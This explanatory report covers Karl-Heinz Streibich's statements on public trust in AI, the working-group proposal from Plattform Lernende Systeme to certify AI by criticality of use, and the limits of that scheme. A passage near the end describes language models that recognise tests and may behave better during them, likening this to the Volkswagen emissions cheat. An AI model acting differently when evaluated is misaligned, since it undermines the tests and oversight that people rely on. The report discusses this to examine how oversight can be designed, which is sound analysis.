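# Karl-Heinz Streibich on trustworthy AI, certification and EU regulation

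## Streibich's offices and the bodies he spoke for

Karl-Heinz Streibich (born 1952) is a German communications engineer and software executive. He ran Software AG, a maker of business software, from 2003 to 2018, and then became a president of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering. In that role he also co-chaired Plattform Lernende Systeme ("platform for learning systems"), an expert network on artificial intelligence that the German research ministry founded in 2017. He held both posts while the European Commission was preparing the AI Act and members of the platform were working out how independent bodies might test and certify AI systems.

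Streibich's public record on trust in AI and its regulation is small, mostly forewords and short quotations. Committees and working groups around him wrote much more, and a reader can easily mistake their views for his. To avoid this, the reader needs to know something about the offices he held and who else spoke through them.

### Career and terms of office

Streibich earned an engineering degree at Offenburg University and started work in 1981 as a software developer at Dow Chemical. He later managed the personal computer business of ITT's German subsidiary, joined Daimler-Benz in 1989, and helped merge its computer services arm into T-Systems. He then led Software AG for fifteen years.

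acatech advises government and the public on technology. Its members are scientists, and its Senate brings in leading figures from technology companies and the large research organisations. The federal and state governments have funded it since 2008; according to acatech's *Jahresbericht 2018* (2019), they raised its yearly grant from 2.5 to 3.75 million euros, with Bavaria supplying the increase. Two presidents lead the academy together, one from science and one from business, an arrangement that acatech (2026) described as embodying the alliance between the two.

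Streibich was acatech's president from business. He succeeded Henning Kagermann, a former chief executive of SAP, on 8 May 2018 at a ceremony with Chancellor Angela Merkel, and stayed on at Software AG until the end of July (acatech, *Angela Merkel pledges to continue the Innovation Dialogues and expand the NPE*, 2018). His counterpart from science was the engineer Dieter Spath. On 19 March 2021 the academy's board elected Jan Wörner, a former head of the European Space Agency, to succeed Spath and serve alongside Streibich (acatech, 2021).

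His own term ended a year later. On 25 March 2022 acatech (2022) announced the election of Reinhard Ploss, who was about to step down as chief executive of the chipmaker Infineon, as his successor. Ploss resigned from the acatech post that December for personal reasons. Thomas Weber took the business seat in March 2023 and Siegfried Russwurm in April 2026. Streibich remained a permanent guest of acatech's board, tasked with promoting digital sovereignty, the ability of people, firms and states to decide freely how they use digital technology.

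Streibich also replaced Spath as co-chair of the platform, though the dates are less exact. Plattform Lernende Systeme's notice of the change, *Change to joint leadership*, is undated, but it refers to his time at Software AG as over, so it must be from after July 2018. By 30 October of that year he was co-chairing a steering committee meeting with the research minister, Anja Karliczek. He probably gave up the chair along with the presidency, in spring 2022. The research minister and an acatech president have always held the two chairs, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), and acatech's *With AI to sustainable growth*, an announcement of the platform's 2022 progress report, lists Ploss as co-chair. Wörner held the chair later, and the computer scientist Claudia Eckert took over from him on 1 July 2025.

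Streibich had been president for 21 months when the Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, and he was still president when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, eleven months before Ploss's election. By the time the final law came into force on 1 August 2024, he no longer spoke for either body, so an official statement from him on the adopted text is unlikely.

### How the platform works

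Johanna Wanka, then research minister, announced the platform in May 2017. The idea had come from acatech and from a forum on autonomous systems within the Hightech-Forum, a government advisory body. Wanka wanted a counterpart to an existing platform on networked manufacturing. *Innovation boost through artificial intelligence*, Plattform Lernende Systeme's launch announcement, reports her call for a "systematic boost" to German AI. Spath, her first co-chair, added a second purpose, an open debate on the legal, ethical and social questions. The platform has since both promoted German AI and examined what could go wrong with it.

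About 200 people belong to the platform, and they work for it unpaid. They sit in seven working groups. Four of these deal with matters that concern every use of AI:

- the underlying technology and data science
- the future of work and human-machine interaction
- IT security, privacy, law and ethics
- innovation and business models

The other three cover particular fields: mobility, health care, and environments hostile to life, such as the deep sea or disaster zones. The groups write discussion papers, scenarios and recommendations. An office at acatech coordinates them. (The academy's project page on the platform still names Streibich and Karliczek as chairs, years after both left office, so it is a poor guide to dates.)

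The steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme sits above the groups and sets the platform's direction. The ministry appointed every member. The platform's progress report for 2020, *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Nutzen der Gesellschaft gestalten*, lists fourteen people. Besides the two chairs, eight worked for companies, including SAP, Bosch, Infineon, Continental and Accenture. Four came from research: the heads of the Fraunhofer research organisation and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, an adviser to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and an ethicist from Tübingen. None of the fourteen represented a trade union or a consumer organisation, though the platform's wider membership includes people from civil society.

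In *Designing AI*, Plattform Lernende Systeme calls itself an "independent broker" between these interests. The same paragraph describes the platform as a project of the research ministry, which in German practice normally means that the ministry pays for it. A minister holds one of the two chairs. The committee's work was also close to government business from early on. Plattform Lernende Systeme reported that at the meeting of 30 October 2018, members advised on the content of the federal AI strategy, which the platform was itself helping to carry out. "Independent" therefore seems fair if it means that no single company or discipline controls the network, but it would be misleading if it meant distance from the government or from the industry that the government wanted to strengthen. The setup has outlasted several changes of minister, and the committee's members were still ministry appointees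 at its seventeenth meeting in June 2026 (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026).

Streibich joined this committee as "business expert". He also belonged to the executive committee of Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, and during his term he sat on the supervisory boards of Deutsche Telekom, Siemens Healthineers, Munich Re and, from 2020, Software AG again. These seats, which are ordinary for a retired German chief executive, gave him ties to companies with a direct interest in how the EU would regulate AI, particularly in medical technology.

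As co-chair, Streibich spoke alongside a serving minister and on behalf of a committee with a majority from industry. A sharp statement on regulation could have embarrassed either, so he was likely to limit his public remarks to positions they all shared. The 2020 progress report is consistent with this. Streibich's foreword contains nothing on certification or regulation, while Wolfgang Wahlster, an ordinary committee member, warns bluntly against over-regulation in an interview a few pages later.

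However, Wörner wrote in his foreword to the next progress report, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Mit KI zu Innovation und nachhaltigem Wachstum* (2022), that regulation must not create unnecessary barriers. An acatech president could evidently say this in a foreword, at least by 2022. Streibich's silence may reflect the office, the earlier date or his choice of subject, so it would be a mistake to infer a hidden opinion from it.

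### Standards, conformity assessment and certification

Much of the debate turned on three terms that people often use loosely. An electric kettle is enough to explain them.

A standard is a written specification that experts agree on in a standards organisation, such as DIN in Germany. The standard for kettles covers, for example, how well the insulation must hold and what must happen when the kettle boils dry. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but it is the easiest way for a manufacturer to show that a product is safe.

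Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold in the EU. A kettle's manufacturer may do this alone by testing the design, drawing up the paperwork, declaring that the kettle complies and putting the CE mark on it. For riskier products, including many medical devices, the law requires an outside body to take part.

In certification, an independent third party confirms, usually for a limited time, that something meets stated standards. A kettle manufacturer, for example, can send its kettle to a testing organisation such as TÜV. If the kettle passes, it may carry the German GS mark ("tested safety") for up to five years. No law requires the manufacturer to do this, but it pays for the test because shoppers trust the mark.

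A kettle with a GS mark has been tested by an outside body, but one with a CE mark may not have been. The German and European texts on AI differ in the same way. The platform's experts wrote mainly about certification, while the Commission based its proposed law on conformity assessment, which the providers of many AI systems could carry out themselves, so support for one does not necessarily imply support for the other.

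### Whose words are whose

The sources on Streibich and AI differ a great deal in how much they reveal about him.

This report gives the most weight to Streibich's own words. They include his foreword to the 2020 progress report, a quotation in a May 2019 press release about the platform's map of German AI research, and a short call for "a broad public debate" in acatech's annual report for 2019. He also co-authored some acatech texts: annual forewords with Spath, a paper on digital sovereignty with Kagermann and Katrin Suder, and one on the resilience of the healthcare system with a team he and the physician Thomas Lenarz led. This report also treats these as his, though a co-author may have written any given sentence.

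The steering committee issued its papers collectively. The important one is a position paper on AI after the coronavirus crisis, which called for trustworthy and certifiable AI, according to the summary in acatech's *Sustainable with AI* (2020). Streibich co-chaired the committee, so he presumably found the paper acceptable, but it doesn't show which parts he argued for or whether he would have put them more strongly or more weakly on his own. One statement in the paper is set apart under his name and belongs with his own statements.

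The working group papers are the most detailed but the least closely connected to Streibich. They include the paper of November 2020 on certifying AI systems (the "certification paper" from here on), which he did not co-write. The platform's short discussion papers state that they give only the opinions of the people who wrote them. Streibich's role as co-chair of the platform does not make such a paper a statement of his own views.

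Streibich's own statements are not always easy to separate from those of the bodies he spoke for. His foreword to the 2020 progress report has a passage on how AI can serve people in industry, training and medical diagnosis. Almost the same wording appears, without an individual's name, in the body of the steering committee's paper, in the English version from Plattform Lernende Systeme. The platform's office may well have drafted both. Similarly, acatech's announcement of the 2022 progress report credits Ploss with a passage about getting people excited for a future with AI, but in the report itself the passage is in the foreword that Wörner signed. Ploss's resignation in between would explain the change.

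The signed statements still have value, because Streibich put his name to them and answered for them. But a co-chair's foreword partly expresses the position of the office, so little can be inferred from small choices of wording.

### Timeline, February 2020 to April 2021

- 19 February 2020: The European Commission publishes its White Paper on AI, with the subtitle "a European approach to excellence and trust".
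- Spring 2020: A working group of the platform publishes a first, short discussion paper on certifying AI systems.
- 16 November 2020: acatech announces the steering committee's position paper, which includes the statement under Streibich's name.
- November 2020: The platform publishes the certification paper.
- December 2020: The German cabinet updates its national AI strategy and raises planned federal investment in AI up to 2025 from three to five billion euros.
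- 21 April 2021: The Commission proposes the AI Act.

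## Why Streibich thinks AI needs public trust

Streibich made his case for public trust in AI in a few short paragraphs across two texts. The first is a statement under his name in *Securing the future with AI*, the November 2020 position paper of Plattform Lernende Systeme's steering committee. The second is his foreword, written a month later, to the platform's progress report, which appeared in English as *Designing Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of society* (2020). The two texts share whole sentences, but each contains parts of the argument that the other lacks.

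### The argument and the right to say no

Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can help secure the future of the economy and society, but a new technology matters in practice only if people can judge its opportunities and risks.
2. To judge it they have to understand it, so society must join the discussion early, while the technology is still taking shape, and the discussion must be balanced.
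3. Public understanding is a precondition for trust and social acceptance.
4. Only with trust and acceptance can society gain the benefits of AI safely and for the common good.

The foreword links the benefits of AI to trust, whereas in the statement Streibich ties them directly to public understanding. These claims differ slightly, since people could understand AI well and still not trust it.

Streibich calls understanding a precondition, which is weaker than saying that people who understand AI will accept it. He says people should be able to accept and shape the use of a technology "or reject it in an informed way". The German text, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Zukunftsfähigkeit mit KI sichern*, has "oder eben informiert ablehnen", where "eben" makes refusal sound like an ordinary outcome. Plattform Lernende Systeme's press release of 16 November 2020, *Zukunftsfähig mit KI*, quotes him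 with the same words. Allowing for rejection means that a debate can be good even if it ends in a no, whereas his argument would otherwise be a plan for public relations in which experts explain AI until everyone goes along.

The foreword and its German original, both from Plattform Lernende Systeme, lack this clause. In the foreword, people only "accept and shape" the technology. Streibich adds that a broad dialogue must continue about how to use AI and which changes to put up with for its sake, so he hardly treats the matter as settled. The omission alone is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

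A bigger problem is that he never explains what should follow when informed people say no. He wants them to be able to decide "individually and socially". An individual can refuse to use a chatbot, but she can't easily refuse the software her bank uses to assess loan applications. A society needs rules for that, and neither text contains any.

### Patients and their data

The foreword's one worked example is medical diagnosis. AI can improve diagnoses, but developers need a solid body of patient data to train it. Streibich writes that patients will provide this data only if they are convinced that their personal data is secure and that the application has some value for their own health.

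Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train software to find tumours on scans, and only one patient in ten agrees to share images. The developers then have little data, and the patients who agreed may differ from the rest in age or health, so the software will probably miss more tumours in the rest. Its poor results then give the next patients less reason to share their scans. If most patients agree, the software works better and later patients have more reason to share. This may be what Streibich means when he says that society can gain the benefits "safely" only with trust, though he doesn't spell it out.

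The example is good because patients' trust affects how well the software performs, as well as how many people are willing to use it. Tanja Rückert, a Bosch manager on the steering committee, made a similar point in the position paper, saying that broad social consensus on AI makes people and organisations more willing to provide data.

However, this argument doesn't generalise very far. The makers of large language models collected enormous amounts of text from the web without first gaining the trust of the people who wrote it, and a factory owner can train a system on data from their own machines. Such developers can build capable systems whether or not the public trusts them. For these cases Streibich would need a different argument, probably that people will refuse to use the systems or will press politicians to restrict them.

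### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

Streibich mentions trust and acceptance together, but trust is an attitude and acceptance is behaviour. A patient trusts tumour-detection software if she believes it will serve her well, and accepts it if she lets the hospital use it on her scan. Trustworthiness is a property of the software itself, such as finding tumours reliably and keeping her images private. She may accept the software without trusting it because the only hospital nearby uses it, or trust bad software because the hospital's brochure is persuasive.

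Regina Ammicht Quinn, the ethicist on the steering committee, distinguished trust from trustworthiness in the position paper. She wrote that somebody has to establish trustworthiness and that users also have to know what a system can and can't do. She said only that trustworthy AI "can engender trust".

Her distinction shows that Streibich's argument is missing a step. Understanding a system should raise people's trust only if the system deserves it, and should lower their trust if the system is faulty. Streibich comes close to making this point when he writes in the foreword that trust can arise from the responsible development and application of AI, but neither of his texts contains the word "trustworthy".

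The committee's paper fills the gap with a definition. AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical, and robust against disruption, failure, tampering and malfunction. (The English version has "legitimate" for the first of these, but the German "rechtmäßig" means lawful.) The ethical part rests on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability. How much a system has to explain depends on whether it merely contributes to a decision or largely guides it. From all this the committee derives seven requirements:

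- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and security
- privacy and good data management
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental well-being
- accountability

Almost all of this originated outside Germany. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of 52 experts, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019 with the same three components, four principles and seven requirements in the same order. The committee cites the group, the OECD and a German ethics project as sources for the requirements. The expert group wanted AI to be socially as well as technically robust, because even well-meant systems can do harm, but the committee's wording covers only technical problems.

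The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called its guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best in the world on the subject. In a piece that appears as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Jascha Bareis, who studies technology policy in Karlsruhe, finds the phrase far from intuitive because it joins a technical term to a social one.

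This objection is right about ordinary language, but it only slightly weakens Streibich's case. One can read "trustworthy AI" as shorthand for saying that the system has certain properties someone can check and that the people behind it behave responsibly. That reading is enough for Streibich's foreword, because he bases trust on how people develop and apply AI.

The ethics centre at the University of Tübingen (IZEW) makes a more awkward criticism. It says most AI guidelines treat trust as a means to something else, such as realising AI's full potential for society, and lump together trust in persons, institutions and technology. Both points apply to Streibich. He wants trust because the benefits depend on it, and the patient in his example has to trust a hospital with her data and software with her diagnosis. His best defence is the clause about informed rejection, which he would have had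 no reason to include if he cared about trust only as a way to get AI into use.

### What "human-centred" adds

In the position paper, the research minister, Anja Karliczek, called for "people-centered" AI. In his foreword, Streibich wrote more simply that Germany and Europe should use AI for the benefit of people. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, but he was more definite in an interview with bdvb aktuell, *Wir brauchen die Aufklärung 2.0* ("We need Enlightenment 2.0").

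*bdvb aktuell* is the members' magazine of a German association of economists and business graduates. The imprint of the full issue, bdvb aktuell's *Corona-Schocks* (2020), dates it to October to December 2020. Streibich still talks about avoiding a second shutdown, so he and the association's president, Willi Rugen, probably met before Germany's second lockdown began that November. The interview therefore belongs to the same few months as the statement and the foreword. (A two-page interview on AI with Peter Buxmann (2021), in the journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering*, followed soon after.)

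Streibich told Rugen that technology has advanced so far that people need something like a second Enlightenment. The first, in Immanuel Kant's time, changed how people dealt with one another, as feudal rule gave way to more independence and a division of labour. The second would have to change how people relate to technology, because it is becoming an integral part of life rather than just a helper.

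Asked what role humans would still play, Streibich gave a fairly bleak answer. He said that the more technology does for people, the more they risk degenerating. In his view, they can no longer run as fast, they are weaker, and specialisation has already narrowed their cognitive range. He expects that technology will soon understand and decide considerably more than people do. He thinks this is why the ethical debate about AI matters so much, but he added that Europeans must not just talk while others develop the technology.

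He gave no evidence for the decline, and the remark about running is more rhetoric than argument. Still, the interview makes "human-centred" somewhat more specific. A system can benefit people by the usual measures and still leave them less capable. A radiologist who relies on software for ten years may make fewer errors but be unable to do the work when it fails. The committee's requirements include human oversight, which is of little use if the person responsible for it has lost the skill.

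The interview also complicates the argument about trust. Streibich wants people to judge AI for themselves, but he expects that they will soon be unable to. If he is right on both counts, there is little time for a competent public debate, which would at least explain why he wants it early.

People could judge AI the way patients judge a surgeon, though Streibich doesn't suggest this. Patients cannot follow what a surgeon does, but they can ask about her qualifications, her results and who is liable if something goes wrong. People could similarly ask who has tested an AI system and for what. "Understanding" AI would then require much less technical knowledge, and much more would depend on the testers.

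### Does understanding raise acceptance?

Many scholars of science communication are sceptical of the "deficit model", the belief that people reject technology because they know too little about it. The steering committee held a mild version of this belief, calling knowledge about AI "a factor" in gaining acceptance. Some evidence comes from TechnikRadar, a regular survey of German attitudes to technology by Streibich's former academy. For the 2025 edition, the polling firm forsa questioned 2,003 randomly selected German speakers aged 16 and over online. The summary, acatech's *Was die Deutschen über Technik denken* (2025), contains no test of what they knew about AI, so education and personal use have to serve as proxies for understanding.

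On average, respondents rated both the benefits and the risks of AI above the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 10. Of the 1,063 who had used generative AI, 65 percent were fascinated by what it could do and half said that it had saved them work, while only 15 percent had become more sceptical of AI. At the same time, 45 percent described its results as only partly correct. Streibich would hope for such findings, but people who already like AI are more likely to try it, so using it may not be what made them favourable.

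Among university graduates, 60 percent use generative AI privately, compared with 45 percent of all respondents. Graduates also worry less that humans will lose importance. But they are more critical of the concentration of digital technology in a few large companies, which 77 percent see as having disadvantages for society, compared with 69 percent overall. Education seems to go with more selective attitudes rather than generally more favorable ones. This fits Streibich's idea that people should be able to judge, and it gives little reason to expect information campaigns to produce approval.

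Age matters at least as much. Among people over 65, 54 percent fear that AI will make humans less important in many areas of life, compared with 23 percent of those under 35. Differences in knowledge seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. General attitudes to technology have also hardly changed since the first survey in 2017, despite the arrival of generative AI and years of public discussion about it.

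Survey respondents saw clearly more benefit than risk in AI that reads medical images, while for AI agents they saw the two as about even. acatech suggests that many people can imagine how better diagnosis would help them personally, which supports Streibich's point about the value to patients. The survey gives less support to his point about security, since 39 percent of respondents prefer free digital services even if the provider collects their data, as long as the service is useful and easy to use. However, that question concerned digital services in general, and people may well guard a medical record more closely than their search history.

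Streibich told Rugen that technological innovation helps if society accepts it, but that people often approve of something collectively and refuse it individually. They want better mobile coverage but don't want the mast nearby, and the same goes for wind turbines. This is one of the better objections to his own emphasis on understanding, because the neighbours may understand the mast perfectly well and still not want to live next to it, so more knowledge wouldn't obviously help. He treated this as an open question, which acatech was going to study in a large project. The objection doesn't refute him, since he claimed only that acceptance requires understanding. But an early and balanced debate could succeed on his terms and people could still refuse to have the technology near them.

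Who explains AI also matters. Asked whom they believe on AI, respondents gave consumer protection organisations 6.5 out of 10, traditional media 4.7, the operators of digital platforms 3.2 and technology influencers 3.0. The steering committee had no consumer organisation among its members, which made it less suited to leading the debate Streibich wanted.

### Does trustworthy AI sell?

The steering committee also hoped that trustworthy AI could become a "distinguishing feature and competitive advantage" for European products. Streibich did not repeat this point in his statement or his foreword. When he talked about competitiveness in the bdvb interview, he discussed the size of the home market and digital infrastructure. It's unclear how much importance he gave the committee's claim.

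Soon afterwards, the Dortmund sociologists Thorben Krokowski and Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen examined whether trustworthy AI is a distinguishing feature or a sales trick (*Vertrauenswürdige KI Made in Germany und Europe*, 2022). Their subtitle uses the committee's word for a distinguishing feature, "Distinktionsmerkmal". According to their institute, the German government and the EU hoped that trustworthy AI would give them a decisive advantage over rivals from the United States and China (Sozialforschungsstelle Dortmund, *Trustworthy AI Made in Germany and Europe*). In *Trustworthy AI* (2024), Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski describe the label as a promise that AI can be transparent, lawful, respectful of privacy, non-discriminatory and reliable.

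American and Chinese companies can also promise trustworthy AI, so the promise gives European firms an edge only if buyers can tell who keeps it and care enough to choose accordingly.

The 2025 survey suggests that private customers may not care enough. Sixty percent of respondents worry about the power of the big technology companies, but only 37 percent would give up some convenience for better data protection. (The text of acatech's summary says "about a quarter", which apparently leaves out those who agreed strongly.) Such answers probably overstate what people would do, since respondents can say they value privacy without giving anything up.

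The committee can fairly reply that its members mostly sell to other businesses. Reinhard Ploss of Infineon argued in the position paper that people must be able to rely on AI in medicine, industrial control and automated driving, and that the ability to certify it would set suppliers apart. As a chipmaker he had an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. A hospital or a carmaker may have to pay when a system fails, so reliability is part of what the product is worth to them, and independent proof of it could justify a higher price. The hope therefore looks reasonable for industrial and medical AI but rather doubtful for consumer apps, where people mostly choose what is free and easy to use.

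## How the platform proposed to certify AI systems

The platform's certification scheme came from its working group members, chiefly Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist at the University of Tübingen; Jörn Müller-Quade, a cryptographer at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology; and Stefan Wrobel, head of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, which specialises in data analysis. They published two papers on it in 2020. Streibich co-chaired the platform at the time but is not an author of either paper.

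The first paper, *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, is a short discussion paper from April 2020 by Heesen and five co-authors that mostly sets out the problem. A certificate reflects a system at one point in time, but many AI systems keep changing. Even a system that has stopped learning can go wrong because its surroundings change or a worn sensor feeds it bad data. Certification also has fixed costs, which are harder for a start-up to bear than for a large company, and uncertified rivals might be cheaper, faster to market and still good. The paper ends with nine open questions, including what to certify, when, in how much detail and by whom.

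The certification paper of November 2020, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel's *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, has the same main title and tries to answer those questions. It lists twenty authors. Some worked for Bosch, SAP, Deutsche Telekom and ABB, and one for the German trade union confederation, but none came from a consumer organisation. Like the committee, they wanted to avoid over-regulation.

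### Which systems need a certificate

The platform assumed that most AI systems need no certificate. It proposed identifying the ones that do by their criticality, a measure adapted from a 2019 proposal by the computer scientists Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft. Two questions determine how critical a system is in a particular use.

An assessor would judge how much harm the system could do where it is used, including harm to life, health and other things the law protects, such as the environment, privacy and fair treatment. The assessor would consider how likely the harm is given how widely people use the system, how severe it would be, how long it would last and whether anyone could contain it. Connections to other systems often increase the risk because a fault can spread, though sometimes those systems provide a safeguard.

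It also matters how much room people have to avoid the system, switch it off or correct it. They may be able to disable a function or choose a rival product, but they have to be able to do so in practice. A privacy setting is of little use to someone who has never heard of it. The more a system does on its own, the less room people usually have to step in.

Criticality rises with the possible harm and falls as people's room to act grows. But Heesen and colleagues give no formula and warn against simply offsetting one against the other. A danger to life counts heavily even if the operator has an emergency stop, and a well-secured robot that allows no intervention may be safer than one that allows it.

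The more critical the use, the more the state should step in. The authors distinguish seven levels:

| Level | What the state requires | Example in the certification paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Nothing, though the maker may adopt a code of conduct or seek a certificate anyway | Spam filter, plagiarism checker |
| 2 | A declaration or commitment by the maker, or a check by its customer | None |
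| 3 | An outside check against rules that companies have agreed among themselves | None |
| 4 | Certification by an accredited independent body | Allocation of university places |
| 5 | Certification by a public authority | Credit scoring by companies with great market power |
| 6 | Official approval against legal requirements, as for new car models | Self-driving cars on public roads |
| 7 (highest) | A ban or restriction | Possibly remote biometric identification |

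The paper doesn't apply both questions to most of these examples, but they are easy to apply to a spam filter. The filter can hide an important message, but its user can look in the junk folder, correct the filter, turn it off or change provider. Because the potential harm is small and the user has many ways to act, a certificate would be a waste of money.

A faulty or biased algorithm for allocating university places can change the course of an applicant's career, even though it endangers nobody's life. Applicants can't avoid the algorithm if they want to study, and they probably can't see how it ranked them. The platform therefore proposed making a certificate compulsory for such a system.

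Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a railway station's cameras with a police list. A wrong match can lead to an arrest, and even a system that makes no mistakes can record where people go. Passers-by may not notice it and can avoid it only by staying away from the station. Because of these risks, the paper considers a ban or restriction.

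The robot vacuum cleaner discussed in the paper shows how criticality can change. It runs while its owner is out, so nobody can intervene, but it can do little more damage than knocking over a lamp. If it also collects data about the home and sends them to its maker, it becomes more critical, though no more autonomous, because it affects the owner's privacy, perhaps without her knowledge.

Sometimes the product stays the same and only its use changes. In acatech's *AI regulation*, Heesen later gave the example of software that detects hate speech. An online forum can use it to remove insults. It will delete some harmless jokes too, but users can complain or go elsewhere. A totalitarian state can use the same software to find its critics, who can't complain or go elsewhere and have far more to lose.

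The main strength of the scheme is that it takes account of how a system is used. A rule based only on the technology would treat the forum and the secret police alike, and would be too strict for one or too lenient for the other. The drawback is that software certified for one use has to be assessed again for another, for example if a court wants to sort petitions with software certified for sorting a company's mail.

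### What an examiner would check

An examiner can assess the product, the company's process for developing and maintaining it, or both. The platform recommended testing the product, with or without the process. A product test might cover the algorithm, training data, design, and effects on people and the environment. Good training data alone would not be enough, since a developer can still build a bad system with it.

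Six minimum criteria apply to every certificate. The appendix to the paper defines them roughly as follows:

- **Transparency and accountability:** People can find out that AI is in use, what happens to their data and how the system works, in as much detail as their role requires.
- **Safety and reliability:** The system never poses an unacceptable risk.
- **No unintended side effects:** The maker prevents harm to people, other systems and the environment, or keeps it small in relation to the benefit.
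- **Equality and non-discrimination:** The system does not treat like cases differently, or different cases alike, without an objective reason.
- **Privacy and protection of personality:** People decide what happens to their data, and the system does not produce false profiles of them, for instance as likely criminals.
- **Self-determination:** Users know that they are dealing with AI, and whether a human confirms its decisions, can veto them or has no part in them.

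A maker can also ask for a "Zertifizierung Plus", which covers four voluntary criteria:

- **Open interfaces:** The system works with other companies' products, which helps to prevent monopolies.
- **Usability and human-centred design:** Users take part in the development, and the system supports them in their work and leaves them room to learn.
- **Sustainability:** The system contributes to the UN's development goals and uses few resources.
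- **Marked limits:** The maker states what the system can't do, and where possible the system calls for human help in legally or ethically difficult situations.

The last of these seems to belong among the minimum criteria. A doctor who uses software to find tumours needs to know which kinds of scan it handles badly in order to use it safely. The minimum criteria do require the maker to disclose the system's accuracy, but an average can hide a serious weakness. The paper itself notes that the Commission's White Paper proposed requiring makers of high-risk systems to state the systems' limits.

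The minimum criteria also have exceptions. If a system is used to avert danger, or if openness would reveal trade secrets, the authors think it can make sense to disclose only that the system is in use, not how it works. The first exception could apply to police software, and many companies could invoke the second.

Most of the test questions are still very general. An examiner can discuss "Is the system transparent?" with a manufacturer, but two examiners could easily reach different answers. One of the few exact questions concerns calibration, which an examiner can measure. If a system gives a group of borrowers a 10 percent risk of default, about 10 percent of them should default. But a well-calibrated system can still wrongly reject more creditworthy people in one group than in another, so passing this test wouldn't show that the system is fair.

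The platform acknowledged that in November 2020 hardly any recognised standards were concrete enough to certify against, and that examiners often lacked tools and expertise. It wanted to build on existing bodies, such as TÜV for functional safety and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) for IT security, with help from research institutes.

### Testing before use and afterwards

The platform proposed that an examiner certify an AI system before it goes on sale. The maker could start the process earlier, when it writes the specification, and have individual components certified. The examiner would then only have to check how the components work together.

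Systems that keep learning in use need regular re-certification, much as German cars need a roadworthiness inspection every few years. The intervals can grow if nothing unusual happens or if the maker can show that further learning won't make the system less safe. A recall always requires a new certificate. If the maker replaces one part, such as a car's lane-keeping assistant, retesting that part may be enough, provided the examiner considers its effects on the rest of the system.

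Under the proposed "freeze" procedure, someone keeps the old version of a system and compares it with the current one to find out what has changed. For tumour-detection software, an examiner could run both versions on the same thousand scans with known diagnoses. If the new version misses tumours that the old one found, the certificate is in doubt.

Heesen and colleagues would allow a re-certification to be less thorough than the first test, and think benchmarks supplied by the manufacturer might suffice. This keeps costs down, but it's hard to reconcile with their emphasis on independent checks, because a manufacturer could choose a benchmark that its product passes.

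### Where the scheme runs into trouble

The platform leaves the thresholds between levels of criticality for regulators to set after a public debate. The state would judge criticality, or delegate the judgment, where it wants to make certification compulsory, and companies would judge it for voluntary certificates. This is a fair division of labour, because how much risk a society accepts is a political question, but the scheme can't do much until the thresholds are set.

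Even detailed rules can leave such judgments unclear. For the *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), researchers worked with experts in computer science and law to sort AI products and projects from the platform's own list of German AI into the classes of the draft AI Act. The draft was much more specific than the certification paper, but the researchers concluded that it needed more concrete wording.

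The proposal also leaves a gap for new uses. Until the state lists a use as critical, the company judges its own system and has an interest in finding it harmless. The proposal partly addresses this with a state-appointed panel of experts that regularly looks for gaps in the rules. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel returned to the subject after the Commission had proposed the AI Act. The subtitle of their *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* calls criticality a necessary but not sufficient component of trustworthiness.

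It is harder to say whether a certificate can stay valid for a system that keeps learning. In acatech's *Certification of AI* (2020), Müller-Quade said that a good certificate must "maintain its validity regardless of technological progress", which is a goal rather than a method. *Certification of AI* points out that a process certificate stays valid when the product later changes, but it shows only that the company works carefully.

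Regular inspections that compare the system with a frozen copy are a better answer, but an incomplete one. If the hospital has bought a new scanner, both versions of the tumour software may do well on the old scans while the current one fails on the new images, so the examiner would need fresh test data each time. In acatech's *Certification of AI Systems* (2020), Wrobel also mentioned letting systems learn through structured updates. An examiner could then test each version before its release. This is probably the most practical approach, and it suits large language models, whose makers generally release them in distinct versions. Testing would still be expensive if a new version came out every month.

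The platform did not discuss general-purpose models in its proposal. Its scheme starts from a system's use, but the same language model can write a birthday poem, summarise a medical record or help with a cyberattack, and the user often decides which long after the model has been examined.

The platform's idea of certifying components could be extended so that an examiner checks the model itself for whatever doesn't depend on its use, such as the security of the system and the documentation of its training data. A hospital's record-summarising tool would then need its own certificate only for the application built on the model. That might work for products with a definite purpose, but it wouldn't for an open chatbot, whose purpose nobody specifies in advance. The platform also defines criticality mainly by the context of use and not by the system's properties, although a model that can help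 with cyberattacks is dangerous because of what it can do.

The scheme also relies on systems behaving the same way in tests as in use. For this reason, the platform wanted virtual and physical test environments, especially for robots. But advanced language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

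A version of this problem arose in the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when software in diesel cars recognised when emissions were being tested and cut pollution only during the test. People had written that software to cheat, but a language model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Identifying a test doesn't prove that the model behaves differently during it. Keeping a frozen copy wouldn't help, since the old version may be just as likely to identify tests as the new one. Road tests helped with diesel cars, and the equivalent for AI is to monitor systems while people use them. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats audits before release as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring in use and investigating incidents. The problem matters for AI agents and chatbots, but much less for software that only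 labels scans.

### What MISSION KI built

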